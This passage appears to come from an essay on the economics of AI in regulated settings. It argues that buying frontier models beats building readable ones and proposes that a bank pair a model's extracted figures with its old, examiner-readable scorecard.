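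The economics favour buying, because a frontier developer spreads its costs over millions of customers, while a supplier of readable medical AI has to recover its costs from hospitals. If each spends $500 million developing a model, that is 1% of sales for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but half of sales for a supplier with revenue of $1 billion.

The checks can contain their own readable objective. A bank could have a frontier model turn an applicant's bank statements into a few figures, such as monthly income and missed payments, and then use its old scorecard to decide on the application. Bank examiners could read the scorecard and compare the figures with the statements. The developer would sell the model without changing the model's architecture.
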